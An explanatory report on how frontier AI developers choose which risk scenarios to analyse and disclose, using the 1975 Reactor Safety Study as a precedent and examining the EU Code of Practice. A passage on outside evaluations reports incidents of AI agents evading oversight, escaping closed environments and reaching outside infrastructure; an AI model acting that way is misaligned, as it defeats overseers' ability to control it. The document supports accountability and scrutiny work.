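# Disclosure of AI developers' risk scenarios and reasoning, and how outsiders check them

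## What a risk scenario is and what an outsider needs to check one

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they assess what severe harm it could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or by escaping its operators' control. They cannot study every way such harm might happen, so their staff choose which chains of events to analyse and which to set aside, for reasons that may be good or bad. Much of this happens in private, and laws, voluntary codes and company policies differ on how much of it a developer must publish, show to a regulator or open to an auditor.

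Someone who reads a list of ten risks can dispute any of them, but needs different information to notice that an important eleventh is missing. Much of the argument about disclosure is over who should have that information. People also disagree about whether it belongs in a risk report, in which a developer sets out the evidence for and against serious risk from its models, or in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

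*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and divides risk assessment into three steps: identification, in which staff find the risks; analysis, in which they work out the causes, consequences and likelihood of each; and evaluation, in which they decide whether the company can accept them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, the stated goal of several of these companies.) Scenario selection, the choice of which scenarios to analyse, falls mostly under identification. Staff never estimate the risk from a scenario dropped at that step, so no later calculation can flag it.

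### From a hazard to a harm

A hazard is a source of danger. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to show how hazard differs from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. An AI model's capabilities are a hazard in this sense. Whether a model that does well on a test of virology knowledge ever hurts anyone depends on who gets access to it, what else those people need to cause harm, and which safeguards hold.

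In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from a single hazard to a concrete harm. In their account, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (human actions as well as technical ones), the points at which a barrier may stop the chain, and the final harm. One of their illustrations starts with the release of a model that can design convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. The chain ends in a minor disruption or a widespread power failure, depending on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the new method and, if they miss it, whether the attacker gets into critical infrastructure. Nuclear engineers map this kind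 of branching sequence in a diagram called an event tree.

Touzet and colleagues complain that public estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model, not its output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks, also concentrate on what models can do and tend to do. The frameworks give less systematic attention to how people will deploy and connect the models. So an outsider who reads a developer's test scores has usually seen only the first step of a risk scenario.

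### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers for one scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still uses this definition and adds a question about the time horizon, since a probability is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers a year or a century.

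This definition treats the list of triplets as the risk itself, so a list that omits a triplet accurately describes a different, smaller risk. Any total an analyst computes from that list also omits the triplet.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents, argued early on that no finite analysis can cover the infinite list of possible scenarios, and that the ones to worry about are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that this was a real limitation but denied that it counted against building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" for every scenario not on the list and estimating its probability as for any other category. The analyst always has some evidence, since nothing in the category has happened yet, and can use Bayes' theorem (the rule for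 revising a probability in light of evidence) to estimate the probability from it.

The repair suits an industry with a long operating record. If a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years without one is 99.95%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance of five years without one is still about 95%. A short clean record therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Frontier AI has only a short record, and its models keep changing. An "other" category also doesn't help with a scenario that someone thought of and then removed.

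Decades later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He argued that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but too often don't, because the regulations do not require them.

### An invented example

Suppose that the staff of a company find three ways in which its model could contribute to mass deaths. Every figure here is invented.

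| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital computers | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Long winter blackout | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. If someone at the company judges the pathogen scenario "not credible" and drops it, the total falls from 16 to 6, a 62.5% reduction. The company then publishes the figure of 6, with careful analyses of the hospital attack and the blackout. A company that faced no pathogen risk could publish the same figure.

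Kaplan and Garrick would fairly object to this arithmetic. They thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. They wanted analysts to present a curve showing the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage, but that curve would not reveal a missing scenario here either. If the three events never coincide, the full list gives a 1.11% yearly chance of at least 100 deaths, a 0.11% chance of at least 5,000 and a 0.01% chance of 100,000. Without the pathogen, the first two figures fall to 1.10% and 0.10%, a change nobody would notice, and the curve stops at 5,000 deaths, which makes the worst case twenty times too small.

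Reading more attentively may not help much either. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of work from 1978, tested how people judge diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. Students and experienced mechanics were both insensitive to missing branches. Reviewers with weeks to spare and their own list of what could go wrong would probably do better. They would do better still if the company told them what it had left out.

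### What a checkable record holds

The example suggests what the company would have to write down for an outsider to catch the omission or conclude that it was justified.

- The candidates that staff considered, with the ones they dropped still on the list. Everything else depends on this.
- The method and the people that produced the candidates. Koessler and Schuett describe scenario analysis, which reasons forward from possible futures, the fishbone method, which reasons backward from a harm to its sources, and taxonomies, which sort known risks into classes. They advise companies to use several techniques, and they warn that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is. A team of network security specialists with no virologist might never list the pathogen, and the names on the record are the only clue to that sort of gap.
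- The reason for each exclusion, in a form that someone can test. The US Code of Federal Regulations has a rule of this kind for an underground nuclear waste store. Applicants may leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, but they must identify all the potential events and document why they left any out. That cut-off works out at about one in 100 million per year. The invented pathogen scenario is 10,000 times more likely, so it would have stayed in. "Not credible", with no number attached, cannot fail any test.
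- The assumptions behind each estimate. Say that the 0.1% for the blackout comes from a 20% yearly chance that a hostile group adapts the model for attacks on utilities, a 10% chance that defences then miss the attack, and a 5% chance that a missed attack causes a long blackout. An outsider who thinks that defences would miss it 40% of the time can redo the sum and get 20 expected deaths a year instead of 5.
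- The estimates themselves, with their uncertainty. If staff can only place the pathogen's probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, that scenario contributes anything from 1 to 100 expected deaths, and the total runs from 7 to 106. Dropping it then looks much less like tidying up.
- What would reopen the decision, such as a new model that gives better laboratory advice, or a safeguard that fails in use.

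Ziosi and colleagues say that a risk register, a common risk management tool, should document the scope and assumptions, how risks were identified, and what changed between versions. In the same survey, however, they report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

Kaplan and Garrick give another reason to keep such a record. Risk depends on what the observer knows, so a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no danger in reaching for his letters. But two rational people with identical evidence must assess the risk the same way. If a developer and an outsider disagree, either their evidence differs or one of them has made a mistake, and a record that shows the evidence lets them find out which.

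### Who sees the record, and what they can do about it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European public institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, but if none are possible, the actor is only providing information at its own discretion. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what an organisation publishes.

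Bovens adds that different forums want different information and judge by different standards. For AI developers three of them matter most.

The public, including journalists, independent researchers and the people who would suffer the harm, can compare companies and protest, but it is a weak forum. Bovens doubted that interest groups and public panels amount to full accountability mechanisms, since many of them cannot impose consequences. The public also should not see everything, because a detailed account of how to release a pathogen could help someone do it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency cannot by itself justify trust in these companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and interpreting them takes expertise.

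A regulator can read the confidential text, ask follow-up questions and, where the law allows, fine the company or stop a release, but it may lack staff. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments for the technical expertise and speed the job needs.

An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and can inspect internal records and interview the people who made a decision. This helps with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, which is that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Auditors seldom have the power to enforce changes, though. Bovens notes that audit offices can expose failings and suggest improvements but usually leave enforcement to parliament, so the value of an audit depends on who receives it. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to company boards, executives and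 in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else.

Redaction can hide which scenarios a company considered. If a company cuts the pathogen scenario from the public version of its report without marking the cut, readers cannot distinguish that report from one by a company that never considered pathogens. A line stating that the scenario existed and naming who outside the company has read it would reveal little.

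### Six conditions for useful scrutiny

An outsider can have the right documents and still do a poor job of checking them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes external scrutiny of large language models worthwhile. It gives two reasons for such scrutiny. Developers may misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, and they may fail to find problems or prefer not to look. Poor scrutiny can also do damage by creating false confidence. The paper's example is Enron, the energy company whose external auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud because they lacked independence from management and worked to formulaic standards. The paper proposes six conditions for effective scrutiny, abbreviated as ASPIRE.

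Outsiders first need access to the models, the other components of a deployed system, and background information about how the developer built and uses them. More access raises the risk that a model or its secrets leak, so the paper suggests controlled, arm's-length access through cloud interfaces.

Anderljung and colleagues use "searching attitude" to mean a readiness to look beyond known risks, and they suggest that scrutineers should resemble scientists more than auditors. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a developer could game a fixed set of AI tests in much the same way. A searching attitude is probably the condition that matters most for finding omitted scenarios, because someone who checks a company against a list will not find the ones it leaves out.

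Proportionality means closer scrutiny for models that are more capable, more novel or more widely used. Aviation regulators already examine a new aircraft design more closely than a change to an old one.

Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who the scrutineers are, who pays them, their scope and methods, what they can access, and what happens to their findings. Scope is a particular concern here because a company that sets it could leave the pathogen scenario out of both its own assessment and the outsider's.

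The resources an outsider needs are time, money and computing power. A rushed certification contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside testing before the release of a frontier model, about as long as OpenAI's GPT-4 spent in evaluation. An outsider also needs expertise from many people, some of it very scarce. Perhaps only a few government bodies know enough to judge a biological weapons risk.

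All this rests on analogies with other industries, not on trials of scrutiny in AI. It also centres on models. Anderljung and colleagues most wanted to know what a model can do, whether people can control it, and what effects it has. An outsider could learn all of that without discovering that staff had dropped a scenario from their list. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including Anderljung, proposed auditing the whole organisation, including its governance records and how it makes safety decisions. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse if those assumptions fail. They also define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

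Lack of access remains the obvious problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have still not included access to developers' live internal systems. It connects this gap with recent incidents in which AI agents evaded oversight, escaped their closed environments and reached outside infrastructure before those systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny.

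## A nuclear risk study whose reviewers could check its scenarios

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which listed many ways a reactor core could melt, estimated how likely each one was, and showed much of the working. Its eleven appendices included one of NRC failure data for plant parts. Outsiders redid some of the calculations and got different answers. They had a harder time finding out what the study team had left out, and some of what they learned about these omissions came from internal memos.

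The study exists because the government withheld an earlier one. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published estimates of the consequences of a worst-case reactor accident, but it could not estimate how likely one was. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bartel, 2016), a 1965 update found much worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to supply probabilities as reassuring context, got figures between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion per year, judged them too optimistic to be useful, and published nothing. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the AEC refused but promised a new study.

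The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. The work took three years and $3 million. From the start, some AEC officials hoped it would prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

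### One accident, forwards and backwards

An event tree starts with something going wrong in the plant and traces what could follow, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If two faults must both occur to cause the failure, the tree joins them with an "and" gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the faults are independent. If either fault is enough, the tree joins them with an "or" gate, and the analyst can add their probabilities as long as both are small.

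The committee that later reviewed the study supplies enough figures to work through one sequence. They come from Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. About six times a year, something significantly upsets the normal running of a reactor. The reactor should respond with a "scram", the rapid insertion of control rods that stops the chain reaction. If the scram fails, some reactors have a second line of defence that automatically switches off the pumps recirculating water through the core, which cuts the power. The sum for one branch of the event tree is then:

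6 upsets a year × 0.00006 (scram fails) × 0.1 (pump trip does not save the core) = 0.000036 core melts a year

That is one in about 28,000 years of running a single reactor. The 0.1 comes from the study team's finding that the pump trip cut the chance of a melt after a failed scram tenfold. It is a simplification because it treats a melt as certain without the trip. The 0.00006 is based on a single event, the one disabled scram system that NRC staff knew of in 659 reactor-years of operation. If operators test monthly, such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is disabled in any given emergency is 1/659 × 2/52. The study team's own figure was four or five times lower.

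Many reactors in 1975 had no pump trip, and for them the same calculation gives about one meltdown every 2,800 reactor-years. The team analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty that added.

A real plant has perhaps billions of such paths. The team discarded those that did not end in a core melt, kept those with an appreciable probability, and grouped them into categories by the size of the radioactive release. It also "smoothed" the categories by adding to each 10% of its neighbours' probability. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong", although it raised the risk estimate, and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. The team said the improbable sequences it discarded added up to very little. The committee saw no reason to doubt this, but did not check it.

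### What the reviewers could check

The draft came out in August 1974 and drew more than 1,800 pages of comments. In the AEC's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), the agency's own regulatory staff asked the team to better explain and justify its methods and results. Environmental groups, physicists, industry bodies and other government departments also commented. In 1977, Congressman Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the final version gave a misleading impression of certainty and comprehensiveness, and he asked for an independent group to rewrite the summary. The NRC offered a technical review instead and appointed seven people under the physicist Harold Lewis to carry it out. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study, and it spent a year on the review.

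According to NRC, Interior Department officials had objected that the study paid too little attention to groundwater. The team had assured commenters that if strontium-90 from a melted reactor seeped through the ground into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues checked this using the study's own numbers, a leak of more than 100 curies a day into a river flowing at 13,000 cubic feet per second. That flow is about 32 billion litres a day, so each litre would carry about 3 billionths of a curie, ten times the limit. Anyone with the report could have done this calculation, which is a good argument for publishing the inputs.

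The dispute over the control rods lasted longer. Multiplying the small probabilities of separate failures is valid only if the failures are independent, and a common cause, such as a fire or a bad batch of parts, can produce several at once. A common cause disabled the scram system at the Kahl reactor in Germany, where the protective plastic coating on every new relay in the scram circuit had not cured properly.

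The study team put the chance of one rod failing at one in 10,000. It then calculated two extremes for the chance of three neighbouring rods failing together: one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and one in a million if one rod failure in a hundred caused the other two to fail. The team took the geometric mean of these figures (the square root of their product) and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", since nobody had any reason to believe the lower extreme. They thought NRC staff should have stopped defending the calculation long before.

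Errors like these made the committee certain that the study understated its uncertainty. The team had said that its estimate of the chance of a core melt might be off by a factor of five either way. Lewis and his colleagues thought five was too small, but could not say what the factor should be or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. Lewis repeated on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had understated the risk, only that it had understated the uncertainty.

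The utilities' research institute, EPRI, disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the results were probably too pessimistic and, if too optimistic, were off by a factor of less than four. If so, the true values would fall within the error band that the committee considered too narrow. Both sides had the same published report, so they could see where they disagreed.

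The report's arguments were hard to follow. It had no index, its pages were not numbered consecutively, and the committee's members had to go from the main text to one appendix and then another. They called this lack of "scrutability" a major failing and said it had crippled many attempts at review. Few organisations had the resources to review the report, and many of the country's experts worked for the reactor industry. The executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more widely than any other part, compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes and hurricanes. Its charts counted only early deaths, not later cancers. Commenters asked for the label "early fatalities", but the team did not add it.

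### What the study left out

Lewis and colleagues thought it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for a demonstration "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted", and counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

The reviewers could not agree on whether the study met even this test. Nobody had found an important missing accident sequence in the three years since publication. Some members argued that if important sequences were missing, warning signs should have begun to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation, so the missing sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Kaplan and Garrick later made a similar case for estimating an "other" category from experience. Some members had a nagging feeling that something would turn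 up. Frank von Hippel of Princeton doubted that anyone could show, for a system this complex, that the total probability of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. At that point, the only evidence for that limit was several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown.

A possible warning had already come in March 1975, between the draft and the final version, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. It was the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor up to then, and nobody reading the study would have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents. The team added an analysis of the fire in an appendix. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air, but the team fitted a standard formula for random failures to that one observation and calculated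 a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The committee pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank has about one chance in seven of going 500 on the next. It was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human mistakes added as little to the risk as the study concluded.

The team also left out sabotage, but said it had done so because nobody could estimate the probability with any confidence. The committee agreed with that decision, and anyone who disagreed could have challenged the stated reason.

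The study handled quality assurance, the checks on whether builders and operators follow a plant's design, very differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, drew attention to two internal memos by a team member called Gilbert. He wrote that the team could either collect only evidence that the checks worked or look at the defects inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred the second approach, though he expected it to lead to a finding that inspectors had caught all the major defects. The study left out a long section drafted on the subject. The team told the committee that the section was not relevant to the task it was written for. Gilbert told the committee that the facts in it were indisputable, but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them and that leaving it out had been the right decision.

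Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge of dishonesty because the team had not adopted the first approach, but they said that even considering it deserved "strong disapprobation". Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of their report. The committee may well have been right about the team's honesty. But Gilbert's reason concerned how readers would use the material, not how much risk it described, and nobody reading only the published study could have objected to that reason, because the study gave no sign that the section had existed.

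### January to March 1979

On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the Commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that peer review had been inadequate, and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. When the study was published, an NRC press release had put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing someone who lived near a plant at one in five billion.

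The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not withdraw the study or give up its method. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or accident sequences if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not base a decision mainly on the estimates. They also had to look for past decisions that had relied on them. Anyone who later received a copy of the study would also get the Lewis report. Newspapers treated the commission's response as a repudiation of the study.

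Ten weeks later, on 28 March, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it while ambiguous signals on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, and they shut down pumps that the core needed.

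The study had covered the general type of accident. Earlier safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which empty a reactor quickly, but the study found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought. It also named human error as an important contributor to risk and predicted that the containment building would hold in an accident of this kind, which it largely did. But the study did not describe the actual sequence. Bartel notes that it included no case in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. The pressurised water reactor it analysed also had a different manufacturer and steam generator design, so the sequences are not directly comparable.

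How well the study anticipated the accident therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The study included a small leak made worse by human error, but not the details an operator could have used to know what to watch for. The committee had come closer on one point, warning that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are inherently hard to analyse.

The general finding was public for more than three years before the accident, but it led to too little change. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the priorities of the NRC's research and regulatory staff still did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks, plant upsets and human error. They thought the study had been most useful for ranking accidents. Its estimate of total risk, the figure featured in the executive summary, was one of its weakest results.

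Robert Budnitz, a member of the committee who later directed the NRC's research, said some forty years after the study that it had missed no important sequences. That seems generous, because by Bartel's account the study covered only accidents that began inside a plant running at full power. Analysts later added fires, floods, earthquakes and other operating conditions, and in 2011 a tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima in Japan.

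### A fixed list and an open-ended search

Before the study, regulators relied on a list of "design-basis accidents" that a plant had to withstand. Current NRC guidance still has such a list, which includes a major break in the reactor's cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a major coolant pump. Engineers chose the events by judging what was credible, so they included the loss of outside power and left out a meteor strike. An outsider can easily check a plant against a list like this.

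Besides omitting some events, the list did not consider what would happen if a safety system failed completely. NRC explained in the study's first appendix that conventional analysis stopped at specifying a design with enough backup systems. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability.

Nuclear regulators now use both fixed requirements and probabilistic analysis. A 1995 NRC policy statement supported wider use of probabilistic analysis as a complement to the older approach. In Britain, EDF Energy has described a probabilistic analysis meant to address "all potential accidents related to the reactor core" that could lead to a release. The open-ended search for possible accidents can also lead to new fixed requirements, though slowly. The 1975 study identified the total loss of a plant's alternating current power as an important accident sequence, and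 the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988.

Peer review improved too. When the NRC drafted a successor study of five plants, its research staff set up a special outside committee in June 1989 to check the methods and conclusions. The final version, published in 1990, drew on fifteen more years of data and gave results similar to the original study's, though it found the plants somewhat safer.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

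Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the wider risk. They want AI regulation to do the same. Some of the nuclear reviewers' complaints apply almost unchanged to AI. A developer would repeat the mistake with the control rods if it multiplied the failure rates of three safeguards against misuse as though they were independent, when all three rely on the same model to recognise a dangerous request. A developer that tests one model and applies the result to its successors is doing what Rasmussen's team did when it studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others.

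The nuclear analysts had drawings of the plant and understood the physics, so in their fault trees they could trace a pipe to a valve and the valve to its air supply. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no complete blueprint of this kind, because a model's internal workings come from training, not part-by-part design. Laboratory tests are also unlikely to establish how a model will behave elsewhere.

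The nuclear team misjudged its uncertainty even though it had failure rates for valves, pumps and switches, many of them from other industries. Where it lacked data, it used expert judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended this for people with long experience of the equipment, comparing them to racing handicappers, whose odds match the results remarkably well over time. They were much more wary of expert judgement where nobody had any experience, which is the case for many of the steps between a new AI model and a catastrophe.

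A reactor is also a bounded system, so the team could start from core melt and search backwards for everything that could lead to it. No single event precedes every serious harm from AI, and much of the chain of events depends on users and computers that the developer doesn't control. The nuclear team could leave out sabotage as impossible to estimate and still cover most of its subject, but an AI developer that left out deliberate misuse for the same reason would miss a large part of the risk it is supposed to assess.

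So a developer that published a single figure for the total risk from its model would be offering the kind of number that the NRC disowned in 1979, with less support for it. Lewis and colleagues thought that when the data are too thin for a reliable estimate, analysts should still use the trees to map out the accident sequences, say plainly where their knowledge stops, and give at most upper and lower bounds for anything they cannot quantify.

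## The EU code: what the regulator sees and what the public sees

Anyone could read the *Reactor Safety Study* and try to redo its calculations. But in the European Union, the fullest account of a frontier AI model's risks goes to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office is better placed than anyone else outside the company to notice a missing scenario, provided the company has to write down enough to reveal the omission.

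The duty to assess these risks comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly frontier models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their developers must evaluate the models, including with simulated attacks; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Article 55 does not mention scenarios or require developers to publish anything.

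Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers severe risks. The Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so.

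In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the 21 probably don't make models advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply to them. The drafters assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

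### One scenario on its way through the code

The invented blackout from the first section can show how the chapter works. Suppose that staff at a company preparing to release a model think of two ways it could help cause one. A criminal group could adapt the model to break into electricity companies one at a time, or a better-equipped group could use it to find a flaw in control software that many of them buy from the same supplier. Staff give the direct attack a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people. They drop the supplier attack after one meeting because they trust the supplier's security. A careful analysis would have given it a 0.02% yearly chance of killing 50,000 people, so the company has left out 10 of the 15 expected deaths a year.

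The company starts by identifying risks (Measure 2.1). Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. In doing so, it must consider past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. Nuclear regulators similarly combine a fixed list with an open-ended search.

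Next the company develops scenarios for each risk. Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires the scenarios, their number and their level of detail to be "appropriate". Staff drop the supplier attack at this step. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The AI Office could therefore object that the supplier attack was necessary because it accounted for two-thirds of the expected deaths, but only if it knew about the scenario.

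The company must then model the risk with state-of-the-art methods (Measure 3.3) and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). Modelling means working out the pathways that could lead to the harm. It builds on the scenarios from the previous step, so the company doesn't work out the supplier pathway. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a box in a grid. Suppose the company's grid has one box for events with less than a 1% yearly chance and more than 1,000 deaths. Both blackouts belong in that box, so the company could report the same rating whether or not it had included the supplier attack.

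Dropping a scenario can also weaken the tests. Evaluators trying to bring out everything a model can do must at least match the skill of the attackers in the company's scenarios (Appendix 3.2). If the company drops the supplier attack, this rule no longer requires them to match the better-equipped group. The company still has a general duty to use state-of-the-art methods, which would lead a conscientious company to test just as hard.

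The company now decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). It writes its own criteria, usually as tiers of model capability, explains why they are good enough, and adds a safety margin in case its tests understated the model's abilities or its safeguards fail. Because the tiers measure capability, a company with the wrong list of scenarios may still put the model in the correct tier, but it would choose its safeguards with the wrong attack in mind. For example, its staff might watch for users who probe an electricity company's network and overlook someone looking for flaws in a supplier's code.

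All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead (Measure 7.2). The second item, what would reopen the decision, is on the first section's list for a checkable record.

Under Measure 7.3, the supporting documentation must tell the AI Office how the company searched for risks beyond the four compulsory ones and how it assumes people will use the model. It must also include the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and all relevant test results. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show officials only flattering examples. The chapter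 has no comparable check on the company's choice of scenarios.

The Model Report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators (Measure 7.4), as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The company must normally involve such evaluators, but it can go ahead without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations, far less than the six months that Anderljung and colleagues had recommended, even though Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code. The evaluators' job is to test the model. The company must give them test sets, training data and earlier results as appropriate, but the chapter does not mention giving them the list of scenarios.

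More detailed records stay with the company unless the AI Office requests them (Measure 10.1). They include full descriptions of the model's architecture, the tests and the safeguards, along with "key decisions" in the risk assessment.

Under Measure 10.2, the company publishes a summary of its Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and no rule requires it to mark the cuts. For the blackout scenario, a paragraph stating that the company had assessed cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable would probably meet the requirement.

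| Information | What the AI Office sees | What the public sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text | A summary, if necessary | AI Office: within 5 business days of the company's final approval. Public: no deadline |
| Reasons for releasing the model | A detailed justification | Nothing required | AI Office: by release |
| Scenarios that staff modelled | Results of the modelling, and the estimates | High-level results, if necessary | AI Office: by release, or up to 15 business days later. Public: no deadline |
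| Scenarios that staff dropped | Nothing expressly required; perhaps some on request | Nothing required | No date |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Those available, within confidentiality limits | Whatever the evaluators publish | AI Office: with the Model Report |
| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing required | The company keeps them for at least 10 years after release |
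| Serious incidents | An initial report, then updates and a final report | Nothing required | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |

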